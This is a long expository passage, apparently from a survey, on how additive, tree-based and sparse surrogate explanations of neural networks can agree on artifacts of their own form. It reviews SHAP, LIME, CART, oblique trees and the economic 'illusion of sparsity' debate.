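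This result does not cover some attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, but Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) cover both in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. They split a network's output into the separate effect of each input and the joint effect of each group of inputs, and prove that all fourteen methods give each input a single score that is a weighted sum of these effects. Shapley values divide a joint effect equally among the group, Occlusion gives the whole of it to every member, and Gradient × Input gives it to none. Deng and colleagues expand the network around a baseline, so a gradient taken at the input itself, as in the table, behaves differently.

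Linear and additive surrogates do not always rank inputs the same way. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) used models of credit risk to test the idea that agreement between SHAP and LIME makes their combination more robust. It reports that the two methods shared eight of their ten top inputs, but the correlation between their rankings of those eight was only 0.43 and not statistically significant. LIME's top input ranked eleventh under SHAP. These surrogates automatically agree that inputs act separately, but they can disagree about the order of inputs. When they agree on the order, this shows that it survives a change of neighbourhood.

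### What happens to interactions

An additive surrogate is more flexible than a linear one because it gives each input a curve instead of a slope. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fit such curves to a network's outputs, using trees or splines (smooth piecewise curves). They first trained networks on a known additive function of ten inputs, each between −1 and 1. One of its terms was x₈⁴ + 2cos(πx₈), which is symmetrical around zero. The additive surrogates recovered this term's curve, whereas a linear surrogate would give x₈ a weight of about zero, since the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other.

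Tan and colleagues then added three interactions to the function and trained a new network. The surrogates added part of the interactions to the curves of single inputs and left the rest as a residual. For example, the term |x₃|^(2|x₄|) averages 1/(2|x₄| + 1) over x₃, and this average appeared as an upward-pointing cusp in the curve for x₄. The term x₁x₂ averages zero over x₁, so the curve for x₂ did not change. The typical gap between surrogate and network rose from 0.07 or 0.08 to 0.35 for both trees and splines.

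Trees and splines both produce the cusp because they approximate the same best additive fit. A reader could easily mistake it for an effect of x₄ alone.

LIME shows the same averaging more starkly. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel in a given shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. If the shape spans p patches, LIME gives each a score of about 1/2^(p−1). With five patches, each scores about 0.06, although switching off any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0. LIME still highlights the right patches, which Garreau and Mardaoui count as a success, but the size of a patch's score is little help in predicting what would happen if that patch disappeared.

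Tan and colleagues also compared five ways of getting additive curves from networks trained on real data. Three used trees, splines and partial dependence, which sets one input to a chosen value in every record and averages the network's outputs. The other two averaged either SHAP values or gradients multiplied by inputs at each value of an input. The table gives the typical gap (root mean squared error) between each explanation and the network. Lower is better, and units differ between columns.

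| Explanation | Bike rentals | Loans | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Fitted splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Averaged SHAP | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Averaged gradients | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Fitting the curves directly worked best, and on the loan data its error was less than half that of the other methods. On the bike data, four of the five methods had errors between 0.92 and 0.96, while the network's error in predicting the real rental figures was only 0.38. Trees and splines can fit almost any single-input curve, so most of their error there probably came from interactions between inputs, which additive models can't represent.

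Individual SHAP values, before averaging, predicted the bike rentals with an error of 0.37, about as well as the network. This is expected, because the SHAP values for any one input always add up to the network's output minus its average output. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that invented scores with the same totals would do equally well on a test that uses only the totals.

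### What agreement between SHAP and LIME can exclude

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, present a visual tool that shows three attribution methods side by side: LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses the structure of decision trees. They tried it on a 200-tree random forest that classifies applicants in a German credit dataset. The methods broadly agreed on several inputs, including the loan's length and amount. They conclude that such agreement is stronger evidence that an explanation is "not an artifact of one particular technique", but does not show that the model is correct, fair or causally valid.

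Their conclusion is right about some artifacts. KernelSHAP and LIME rely on random samples, while TreeSHAP calculates its scores from the trees, so a match is unlikely to result from an unlucky sample. Three separate programs would also rarely share the same bug. LIME weights its samples differently from SHAP, so a match suggests that the weighting did not determine the result. However, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so their agreement is mainly a check on the calculation.

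Agreement cannot rule out an artifact of additive scoring itself. In the earlier example, 3x₁ + x₁x₂, SHAP and LIME with equal weights both give x₂ a score of +0.5 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and −0.5 otherwise. XALIGN groups cases by the value of an input and displays the average score in each group, so these scores would cancel. All three methods would wrongly show no effect for x₂, as the linear surrogates did.

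XALIGN includes one check from outside the family. It displays how often each range of an input appears in rules extracted from the forest, and those rules can combine conditions. For an input called "other installment plans", the three attribution methods agreed but the rules pointed the other way, and Kathirgamanathan and colleagues advise caution about that input. The rules are not decisive either, because a split deep in a tree adds to the count even if few applicants reach it. But someone who looked only at the three attribution methods would have seen no disagreement.

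*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 features from inside a language model, then changed each feature and recorded the effect. For a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the features), SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method gave the same results. Their scores had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects. Their correlation with the direction of the effects was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero, so the methods' agreement was no guide to which way a feature pushed the model. The probe's own weights had a correlation of 0.410 with direction.

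### The case for additive summaries

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that Shapley values are the only additive explanation that meets four conditions, including that the scores add up to the output. Deng and colleagues find that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide each joint effect entirely among the inputs that produced it. These are good reasons to choose either method if one number per input is required. But the proof assumes the additive form, so it cannot show that one number per input is enough.

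A stronger defence is that interactions may matter little in practice. Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt predictors by adding up the curves from explanations of four types of model, including neural networks, on 13 real datasets. They measured accuracy on the classification tasks by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The original models averaged 0.917, an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes 0.900, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP 0.895. On these tasks, the additive summary alone predicted outcomes almost as well as the original models.

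The summaries matched the models less closely than they matched the outcomes. Even after Selbæk and Hammer rescaled the curves to fit each model's outputs, the SHAP curves explained 82% of the variance in those outputs, the partial dependence curves 81% and the LIME curves 76%. A regulator who wants to know why a bank's network refused one applicant needs to know about the unexplained variance, which may be concentrated in a few cases.

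Additive surrogates are also good evidence on questions where they could disagree. Tan and colleagues checked whether a credit network's output rose or fell steadily with each of 16 inputs, as FICO, the credit-scoring company, expected. Fifteen behaved as expected. For "months since most recent trade open", all the explanations showed a rise where FICO expected a fall. An additive curve can slope either way, so this consensus is evidence about the network's average behaviour.

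Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the inputs are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive fit, and the variance it leaves unexplained is exactly the share due to interactions. This result doesn't hold for dependent inputs. On the real datasets, 48% of the results from other explanation methods exceeded the fit that would be the maximum under independence. An analyst with correlated inputs should therefore fit an additive surrogate directly and report its error.

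That error covers the whole dataset. For a single output, Kumar and colleagues propose Shapley residuals. To calculate an input's residual, they list its contribution to every subset of the other inputs, find the closest match in which those contributions are as consistent as possible, and take the difference. The residual is zero only if the input adds the same amount regardless of which other inputs are present. In the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, only x₁ has a residual of zero, whereas in x₁ + x₂ + x₃ all three inputs do, so the residuals distinguish the two functions.

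In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model scores applicants by g + d − 2gd, where gender g and department d are each +1 or −1, and admits those with a positive score. At g = d = 1 the score is 0, so the model rejects the applicant. Both Shapley values are also 0, although changing the applicant's gender would have led to admission. Gender contributes +1 when the department is unknown and −1 when it is known, and the two cancel. Contributions also nearly cancelled in a decision tree trained to detect whether an office is occupied. At one light level, light added 0.16 to the estimated probability if the hour was unknown and subtracted 0.24 if the hour was known to be 10, so its Shapley value was close to zero.

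Residuals require the value of every subset, which limits them to about 20 or 30 inputs. A cheaper check follows from Deng and colleagues' formulas. If both methods use the same baseline, an input's Occlusion score minus its Shapley value equals

Σ (1 − 1/|S|) J(S)

where J(S) is the joint effect of a group S of two or more inputs, and the sum runs over all groups that include the input. A non-zero difference proves that the input interacts with others. For gender in the admissions example, the Occlusion score is −1 and the Shapley value is 0. A difference of zero is weaker evidence, because joint effects of opposite sign can cancel.

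Analysts can also extend the scores to groups of inputs. Shapley–Taylor indices score groups up to a chosen size, and Tan and colleagues' surrogates can include curves for pairs or triples. People can then inspect some of the residual, but the summary becomes harder to read. With twenty inputs, there are 210 scores for single inputs and pairs. If three inputs act jointly, an index that stops at pairs spreads their effect over the pairs, just as SHAP spreads the effect of a pair over its two members.

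## What do tree surrogates agree on whatever the network does?

An analyst who distrusts additive scores may turn to decision trees, because they can represent interactions and linear and additive surrogates cannot. But trees also have a fixed form. Ordinary trees always approximate a network with cut-offs on single inputs, and small trees often contain interactions that the network doesn't have.

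### Why every boundary is a step

The standard algorithm for fitting a tree to a network's outputs is CART, which Cattaneo, Chandak and Klusowski (2023), in *Convergence Rates of Oblique Regression Trees for Flexible Function Libraries*, describe. At each node, it considers every test of the form "is input j at most b?" and chooses the one with the largest value of

Σ_node (y − ȳ)² − Σ_left (y − ȳ_left)² − Σ_right (y − ȳ_right)²

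where y is the network's output on an example and ȳ is the average output in each group. CART then repeats the search within the two new groups. Each leaf outputs the average of its examples.

Each test in the tree involves only one input, so each leaf covers a box with sides parallel to the axes. With two inputs, every boundary is horizontal or vertical.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are uniform between 0 and 1, and the network outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. Its boundary is a diagonal of the unit square. A tree can approximate the diagonal with a staircase by cutting x₁ into k equal strips and giving each strip one threshold on x₂, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. This takes 2k leaves. In each strip, the tree and the network disagree on two small triangles with a total area of 1/(4k²), which adds up to 1/(4k) of the square over all k strips. Twenty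 leaves give 97.5% fidelity, and 50 give 99%.

The 20-leaf tree has nine thresholds on x₁ and ten on x₂, none of which exist in the network. Between x₁ = 0.2 and x₁ = 0.3, for example, the tree approves applicants whose x₂ exceeds 0.75. A reader would conclude that x₁ makes no difference within this strip and suddenly matters at 0.3. In the network, the required x₂ falls linearly as x₁ increases. The network approves an applicant at (0.29, 0.74) and refuses one at (0.21, 0.77), while the tree does the opposite.

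Comparing many good trees would remove some of these errors. Strips of slightly different widths give almost the same fidelity, so the cuts fall in different places in different trees, and the consensus rule would discard any particular cut. But the rule would keep the claim that cut-offs on single inputs decide the outcome, because every tree in the family is built from such cut-offs.

Greedy fitting can make even a particular cut look reliable. On large samples from this network, the first split always falls very close to 0.5, on one input or the other, because that cut reduces the mean squared error most, from 0.25 to 0.1875. With more data, the split falls even closer to 0.5, although nothing special happens in the network there.

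### How three leaves create an interaction

Now suppose the network outputs x₁ + x₂ itself, which contains no interaction. The variance of its output is 1/6. Splitting on x₁ at c reduces the mean squared error by c(1 − c)/4, and splitting the group below c on x₂ at 0.5 reduces it by a further c/16. The total is largest at c = 5/8, where it equals 25/256, or 59% of the variance. No other three-leaf tree does better than this one:

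| Leaf | Output |
|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0.625 and x₂ ≤ 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| x₁ ≤ 0.625 and x₂ > 0.5 | 1.0625 |
| x₁ > 0.625 | 1.3125 |

In this tree, x₂ matters only when x₁ is at most 0.625. Three mirror-image trees fit equally well and also show an interaction. They swap the two inputs, split the upper group instead of the lower one, or do both. The best three-leaf tree without an interaction cuts one input into thirds, ignores the other, and explains only 44% of the variance. Therefore, unless the tolerance exceeds 14% of the variance, every tree in the Rashomon set shows an interaction that does not exist. All linear surrogates correctly show none, as they would for any network.

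The false interaction disappears when the tree has four leaves, because the best four-leaf tree cuts both inputs at 0.5 and explains 75% of the variance. It returns with five leaves, which cannot form the complete grid of boxes that a tree needs to use both inputs without an interaction. An analyst can therefore detect this artifact by changing the number of leaves.

Finite samples cause a similar problem in larger trees. Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2014), in *Letter to the Editor*, explain that if two inputs have separate effects, the ideal tree splits on one input and then splits both branches on the other, with the same effect in each. Random variation makes this pattern extremely rare. One branch may stop early, or the two may split on different inputs, so a tree "almost always looks as if there were interactions". They add that no standard method can tell from the trees of a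 random forest alone whether an apparent interaction is real. In the three-leaf example, however, a branch stops early even with unlimited, noiseless data.

### What greedy fitting misses and favours

Greedy trees can also miss interactions that do exist, such as x₁x₂ in the earlier example with inputs of ±1. Neither x₁ nor x₂ looks useful until the tree has split on the other, so the algorithm tends to split on irrelevant inputs. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) proves that when the network has d independent ±1 inputs, the number of examples the greedy algorithm needs grows exponentially with d, even without noise. For the best-fitting tree overall, the number grows only with the logarithm of d, but finding that tree takes far more computation.

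They also identify which functions cause the problem. Greedy fitting generally succeeds if the network can be written as a sum of products of inputs, ordered so that each term introduces at most one new input. The earlier example 3x₁ + x₁x₂ meets this condition. A greedy tree splits on x₁, then on x₂ in both branches, and reproduces the network exactly with four leaves, capturing an interaction that every linear surrogate misses. The product x₁x₂ alone fails the condition because it introduces two inputs at once.

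On the unit square, greedy trees have difficulty with functions such as XOR, where the output depends on whether both inputs lie on the same side of 0.5. Multiplication doesn't cause this difficulty, because the average of x₁x₂ rises with x₁ when both inputs run from 0 to 1, so a first split helps. *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) points out that XOR is a tree of depth two, yet CART fails to find it. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) proves that the first greedy cut lands at a random position and that the next cuts go to 0.5 on the other input. If the first cut is at v, the resulting tree is wrong on a fraction |v − 0.5| of the square.

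Whether the analyst notices depends on the stopping rule. The random first cut changes position when the tree is refitted, which is a warning, but the analyst won't see this variation if the program requires a minimum improvement, because it then returns a single leaf every time. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) shows that an algorithm can recover the interaction by looking two splits ahead.

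CART also favours inputs with many possible cuts. An unordered input with two categories can be cut in one way, one with four categories in seven ways, and one with twenty in 524,287 ways. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* simulated 120 examples in which only a two-category input carried information. Even when the chance of a positive outcome was 30% in one category and 70% in the other, how often a standard random forest selected each input did not reveal which one was informative. Conditional inference trees avoid this bias by choosing inputs with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories.

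This bias should be milder in surrogates, because the network's outputs contain no noise and the analyst can generate more examples. It is more likely to persist deep in a tree, where few examples reach each node, unless the algorithm queries the network for more examples, as TREPAN does.

### Trees with slanted splits

An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of inputs at each node, such as whether x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, so its boundaries can run at any angle. It reproduces the diagonal network exactly with one split. An ordinary tree is the special case in which each test uses only one input.

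Cattaneo and colleagues explain, however, that finding the best oblique split is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. With 1,000 examples and 20 inputs, an exhaustive search needs at most 20,000 evaluations for an ordinary split and over 10⁴⁷ for an oblique one. Practical algorithms therefore look for good splits that may not be the best.

Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, fitted such trees to part of VGG16, an image-recognition network they had tuned to distinguish 16 classes, such as goldfish and fire engines. The trees' inputs were the activations of 8,192 neurons in the last convolutional layer, so the trees imitated only the layers after it. The fitting algorithm starts from a complete tree with random weights and repeatedly re-optimises the nodes at each depth while holding the others fixed. A penalty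 pushes most weights to zero and prunes the tree.

| Model | Nodes | Neurons used | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | – | 8,192 | 6.79% |
| Oblique tree, weak penalty | 51 | 4,423 | 7.62% |
| Oblique tree, medium penalty | 39 | 1,366 | 7.90% |
| Oblique tree, strong penalty | 31 | 408 | 9.56% |
| Ordinary tree (CART) | 1,381 | 619 | 21.2% |
| Linear classifier, no penalty | – | 8,192 | 8.04% |

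These errors are measured against the true labels, so they show accuracy rather than fidelity to the network. Hada and colleagues also trained the trees on the true labels, which they considered equivalent to training on the network's predictions because the network made almost no errors on its training images. They report that the medium tree's predictions were almost identical to the network's. For LeNet5, a smaller network that classifies handwritten digits, an oblique tree with 27 nodes had a test error of 1.67%, compared with 0.61% for the network.

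The ordinary tree was much larger and much less accurate, which suggests that cut-offs on single neurons describe this network badly. Hada and colleagues also tested the medium tree's account on VGG16 by using the tree to choose which neurons to silence so that every image would reach the leaf for a chosen class. VGG16 itself then assigned nearly all images to that class. Silencing neurons chosen with the ordinary tree, or with a sparse linear classifier, did not have this effect.

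More recent work has concentrated on training. *Hinge Regression Tree* (2026) fits oblique splits with a Newton method, and *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) uses gradient descent. *Optimizing High-Dimensional Oblique Splits* (2025) studies splits that combine only a few inputs, and finds that the running time needed grows at least in proportion to the number of ways to choose those inputs. There are about 92 billion ways to choose three neurons from 8,192. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, attach a sparse oblique tree directly to convolutional layers, so the tree makes the model's decisions instead of imitating them.

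### What oblique trees still impose

*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) proves that oblique trees can represent exactly the same functions as a special type of network whose output is constant within each region of the input space. If the target network outputs x₁ + x₂, an oblique tree with one split at x₁ + x₂ = 1 explains 67% of the variance, more than the best ordinary tree with three leaves. But the tree's output jumps from 2/3 to 4/3 at the split, while the network's output changes smoothly. The borders between a tree's regions are also flat, so if a network outputs yes inside a circle, every oblique tree that approximates it produces a shape with straight sides.

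Trees also impose a hierarchy. Hada and colleagues found that their 31-node tree, which has one leaf per class, grouped the classes mainly by the background of the images. For example, road vehicles shared one branch and land animals shared another. The grouping can differ between trees, so it may reflect something in the network, but any tree with 16 leaves arranges its classes in some hierarchy. The unpenalised linear classifier has no hierarchy, and its error was only 0.14 percentage points higher than the medium tree's. The tree's accuracy is therefore little evidence that the network sorts images in stages.

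Penalising an oblique tree's weights makes it depend somewhat on the axes again. Hada and colleagues applied a rotation that mixed all the neurons' activations without losing information. An unpenalised oblique tree was as accurate as before, because its slanted splits can compensate for a rotation. When a strong penalty forced the tree to use few of the mixed features, its error rose to 11.3%.

### When thresholds are the wanted description

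When inputs come in familiar units, people may want thresholds even if the network has none. A loan officer can check whether an applicant's income is below 30,000, but a weighted sum of income, debt and credit history may have no meaning outside the tree. Some weighted sums are familiar, however. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) compares the sums in its oblique trees to the health indices that engineers use for bridges, and the splits to maintenance triggers.

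*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) fits a tree to a language model's decisions and splits inputs only at thresholds from the system's existing tests, so that "a learned rule reads like a hand-written threshold". Because people set these thresholds before fitting the tree, readers are unlikely to mistake them for discoveries about the language model.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, defend a similar approach for a small network that classifies abalone, a type of shellfish, by age. Their surrogate consists of boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The boxes must match every recorded output of the network, and an algorithm revises them whenever a new output doesn't fit. The researchers chose this form because it is useful, and they do not claim that it reflects the network's reasoning.

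Some target models do use thresholds. A random forest consists of ordinary decision trees, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that converts any random forest into a single tree with identical outputs.

For the diagonal network, a four-leaf tree gives an easily remembered rule for approval: x₂ must exceed 0.75 if x₁ is at most 0.5, and 0.25 otherwise. The rule matches 87.5% of the network's decisions, which may be enough for a quick summary, but it is a poor basis for advice. According to the tree, an applicant at (0.45, 0.54) must raise x₁ by more than 0.05 or x₂ by more than 0.21 to be approved, although the network requires an increase of just over 0.01 in either.

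## Does a preference for few inputs create the appearance that few inputs matter?

Analysts often want surrogate regressions, rule lists and trees to be short, because two hundred coefficients are too many to take in. The surrogates then all use few inputs, and a reader may conclude that the network does too. If the inputs are correlated, a short surrogate can have high fidelity even if the network uses many inputs, so the surrogate's errors do little to reveal the mistake.

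### How penalties and limits remove inputs

A linear surrogate is sparse if most of its coefficients are zero. Write E for its mean squared error. Common ways of choosing the coefficients include:

| Method | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| Hard limit | E, with at most k non-zero coefficients |
| Charge per input | E + c × (number of non-zero coefficients) |
| Lasso | E + λ × (sum of the coefficients' absolute values) |
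| Ridge regression | E + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients) |

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and stops at zero. Ridge regression divides each coefficient by 1 + λ, so it shrinks them all but removes none. Suppose a network multiplies each of a hundred such inputs by 0.1 and adds the results. Its output has a variance of 1, but a lasso fitted to that output with λ = 0.2 removes all hundred inputs and predicts a constant.

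A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. Analysts can limit its length or add a penalty for each rule. If the penalty equals 1% of cases, a rule is kept only if it corrects at least 1% of the decisions. Ten rules that each correct a different 0.9% would all be dropped, although together they correct 9%.

In statistics, sparsity is an assumption about the truth as well as a feature of the model. Athey and Imbens (2019), in *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About*, call even approximate sparsity a very strong assumption. They quote a textbook's defence that a sparsity penalty will work badly if the truth is not sparse, but that in that case "no method can do well". This is a reason to try a sparse model when data are scarce, but it is not evidence that few inputs matter.

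### Ten inputs that look like one

Suppose a network outputs the average of ten inputs. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The output has a variance of (10 + 90 × 0.9)/100 = 0.91, and its covariance with any one input is also 0.91. The best surrogate that uses only x₁ is therefore 0.91x₁, which explains 91% of the variance. The best surrogate with m inputs explains

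0.91m / (0.1 + 0.9m)

The share of variance explained is about 96% with two inputs and 100% with ten. The second input adds only 4.8 percentage points, so a penalty of 5% of the variance per input leaves just one input in the model.

Ten surrogates tie for the best score, each using only one input, and a different one in each case. All ten imply that one input is enough, but the network uses all ten inputs equally. Raising any input by 1 while holding the others fixed raises the network's output by 0.1. A one-input surrogate predicts that the output will rise by 0.91 if the input is the one it uses, and won't change if it is any of the other nine.

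The surrogates' spurious consensus is about how many inputs matter. An analyst who compares the ten lists of inputs will find that they have nothing in common and will rightly decline to say that any particular input matters, but may still report that the network relies on a single input whose identity is uncertain. The tie in variance explained is evidence against this. If the network used only x₁, the surrogate with x₁ would explain 100% of the variance and each of the others only 81%.

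Rule lists can produce the same consensus. If the inputs are normally distributed and the network approves everyone whose inputs have a positive average, the single rule "approve if x₁ is positive" matches 90.3% of the network's decisions, and the same rule applied to any other input also matches 90.3%.

The lasso, by contrast, keeps all ten inputs in this example and gives them equal weights when queries are unlimited, unless the penalty is large enough to remove them all. The weights are equal because if two of them differed, swapping them would give an equally good solution, and averaging the two solutions would reduce the error without increasing the penalty. In a small sample, chance differences between the inputs break the symmetry, and a strong penalty can then drop some of them.

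Real data often resemble this example. Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025), in *Bad estimation, good prediction*, study a model in which a few hidden factors drive both the outcome and many measured inputs, as biological pathways may drive the activity of thousands of genes. The true coefficients can then be spread over all the inputs. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) derives a similar result for economic data. Bratsberg and colleagues prove that the lasso can still predict well with few inputs, and that the bound on its error falls as the number of available inputs grows. They cite a breast cancer dataset in which several different sets of 70 genes predicted survival equally well, and warn against reading biological meaning into the genes a sparse model selects.

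### The illusion-of-sparsity debate

In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) tested whether economic data support sparse models when the method also allows dense ones, in which many predictors have small effects. In their model, each coefficient is zero with probability 1 − q. Otherwise it comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²γ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. A q near 0 means a sparse model, and q = 1 is ridge regression. A small γ shrinks the coefficients strongly.

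They estimated q and γ from the data, starting from the assumption that every value of q was equally likely. Estimating the two separately matters because a model that cannot shrink its coefficients can avoid overfitting only by dropping predictors. They write that sparsity would then "emerge almost by construction".

| Outcome | Possible predictors | Observations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 23% of predictors, unclear which |
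| Economic growth in 90 countries | 60 | 90 | Dense |
| US stock market premium | 16 | 68 | Leans dense, but the data say little |
| Returns on individual US stocks | 144 | About 1.4 million | Intermediate, unclear which |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Sparse |
| Court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | Dense |

Only the murder data favoured a model with very few predictors. One of them, squared income, appeared in 65% of the models drawn from the posterior distribution. In the other five datasets, no predictor was systematically excluded. When Giannone and colleagues looked only at models with a low q, clearer patterns of selection appeared, so a researcher who had insisted on sparse models would have found signs of sparsity.

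On simulated data with 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 mattered, the method generally recovered the share that mattered unless the predictors explained very little of the outcome. The lasso greatly overstated sparsity when all 100 mattered. On the real data, models with only a handful of predictors forecast less accurately except in the murder data, although the differences were small for the stock market premium. Choosing a single small model usually did worse than averaging many small ones.

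Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, replied that the prior favoured dense models. Using five of the six datasets, they noticed that many predictors with a high probability of inclusion had coefficients very close to zero. Including such a predictor makes almost no difference to the fit, so the data provide little evidence on whether to exclude it. They then ran three experiments.

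First, they added two columns of random numbers to each dataset. The model included these columns in at most 4% of draws for the murder data and in 12–21% for industrial production and the court rulings. But it included them in about 55% of draws for economic growth, and for the stock market premium it included one in 71% and the other in 48%. One random column was the third most frequently included of the 18 predictors of the premium.

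Second, they replaced the normal distribution with a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails and so makes large coefficients more plausible. With the fattest tails they tried, only 7 of the 130 predictors of industrial production appeared in more than half of the draws, and a researcher could easily read this as a sparse model. For the court rulings, the number fell from 106 to 30 of 138.

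Third, they simulated 68 observations of 16 predictors, of which only three mattered. The model found the right three when there was little noise. With more noise, it included some irrelevant predictors in over half of the draws and often missed one of the relevant ones.

These experiments seriously weaken any claim about the exact share of predictors that matter. They are weaker evidence against the finding that small models forecast worse, because none of them compares forecasts. The premium data are also a weak test, because the model starts with an even chance of including each predictor and 68 noisy observations barely change that chance. Fava and Lopes still agree that researchers should not assume sparsity without evidence.

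Gruber and Kastner (2023), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, show the effect of the prior even more directly. They fitted vector autoregressions (VARs), which predict each of several economic series from the recent values of all of them, to 21 quarterly US series under many priors. They measured sparseness on a scale from 0, where all coefficients are equal in size, to 1, where only one is non-zero. Sparser priors generally gave sparser results. In models with two lags, the coefficients that link each series to the previous quarter's values of the others scored 0.60 under a traditional dense prior and 0.83 under the horseshoe, a sparse prior.

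Comparing forecasts did not establish whether sparse or dense models were better. A modified horseshoe prior had the best overall score, but a dense prior was competitive until the financial crisis of 2007–08, and the ranking varied between series. A weighted average of sparse and dense models, updated as new data arrived, was almost never worse than any single model.

Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, avoid choosing a prior by comparing the lasso with ordinary least squares, which has no penalty. If the truth is sparse, the lasso's squared errors should be only slightly larger than those of least squares. They applied this test and a related one to seven outcomes from three published studies, and at least one test rejected sparsity for six of the outcomes. In the study that supplied the murder data, sparsity was not rejected in the regression that predicts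 murder, as Giannone and colleagues would expect, but it was rejected in the one that predicts abortion rates from the same controls.

They also found that sparse estimates depend on how researchers code the inputs. In a study of Black workers' jobs after the Second World War, one estimated effect ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 depending only on which redundant columns they dropped, a choice that does not affect least squares at all. The ten-input network shows why coding matters. If an analyst supplies the average as an input, the network uses one input instead of ten. Giannone and colleagues point out that a recoding that makes a model sparse always exists after the fact, so a claim of sparsity means something only for inputs chosen in advance. (Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn their own inputs, so this safeguard is not available for them.)

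Recent work on asset pricing mostly favours dense models. In *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo*, Dickerson, Julliard and Mueller (2026) considered 18 quadrillion combinations of factors that researchers have proposed to explain the returns on stocks and corporate bonds. Only a handful of factors were individually likely to belong in the model, but it took dozens to capture the underlying risks. An average over all the combinations explained returns better than any small model, and it performed worse under a prior that imposed sparsity. Removing the most likely factors reduced performance only slightly because other factors captured the same risks, much as the ten correlated inputs can substitute for one another.

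There is also some evidence for sparsity. In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026), a dense model performed better when there were fewer candidate features, but a sparse model performed slightly better with the largest set, with a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of 3.59 against 3.53. *Testing for sparse idiosyncratic components in factor-augmented regression models* (2023) suggests that several economic datasets have a sparse part on top of a dense one, which a comparison of purely sparse and purely dense models would miss.

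Letting the degree of sparsity vary is therefore a useful test. If an analyst allows dense models and the result is still sparse, as with the murder rates, the sparsity is unlikely to come from the penalty alone. If the result changes from sparse to dense, the original consensus depended on the penalty. But the prior that allows dense models has its own bias, so a dense result needs the same check with a different prior.

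### Applying the test to a network

All of these are models of data. The main statistical reason for a sparsity penalty is to reduce errors from small samples, and this reason does not apply to a network that analysts can query at will. Kolesár and colleagues recommend least squares unless there are nearly as many inputs as observations, which an analyst can always avoid by running more queries. Any remaining penalty only makes the surrogate readable.

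The analyst can therefore fit a surrogate with all the inputs first, then find the best one for each smaller number of inputs and report every fidelity. It also helps to repeat this with artificial examples in which the inputs vary independently. For the ten-input network, the variance explained would be:

| Inputs allowed | Correlation of 0.9 | Independent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 10% |
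| 2 | 96% | 20% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The figures for correlated inputs show how many inputs a person needs to predict the network's output on typical cases, while the figures for independent inputs show how broadly that output depends on the inputs. A regulator who wants to know what would happen if an applicant changed one fact needs the figures for independent inputs. But these are based partly on unrealistic cases, such as applicants with huge savings and no income, on which the network may behave differently than on real applicants.

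The first experiment of Fava and Lopes also applies here. An analyst can add random columns that the network never receives and measure how often the surrogates use them. If the surrogates use these columns often, the fitting method includes inputs too readily, and a long list of inputs is weak evidence that many inputs matter.

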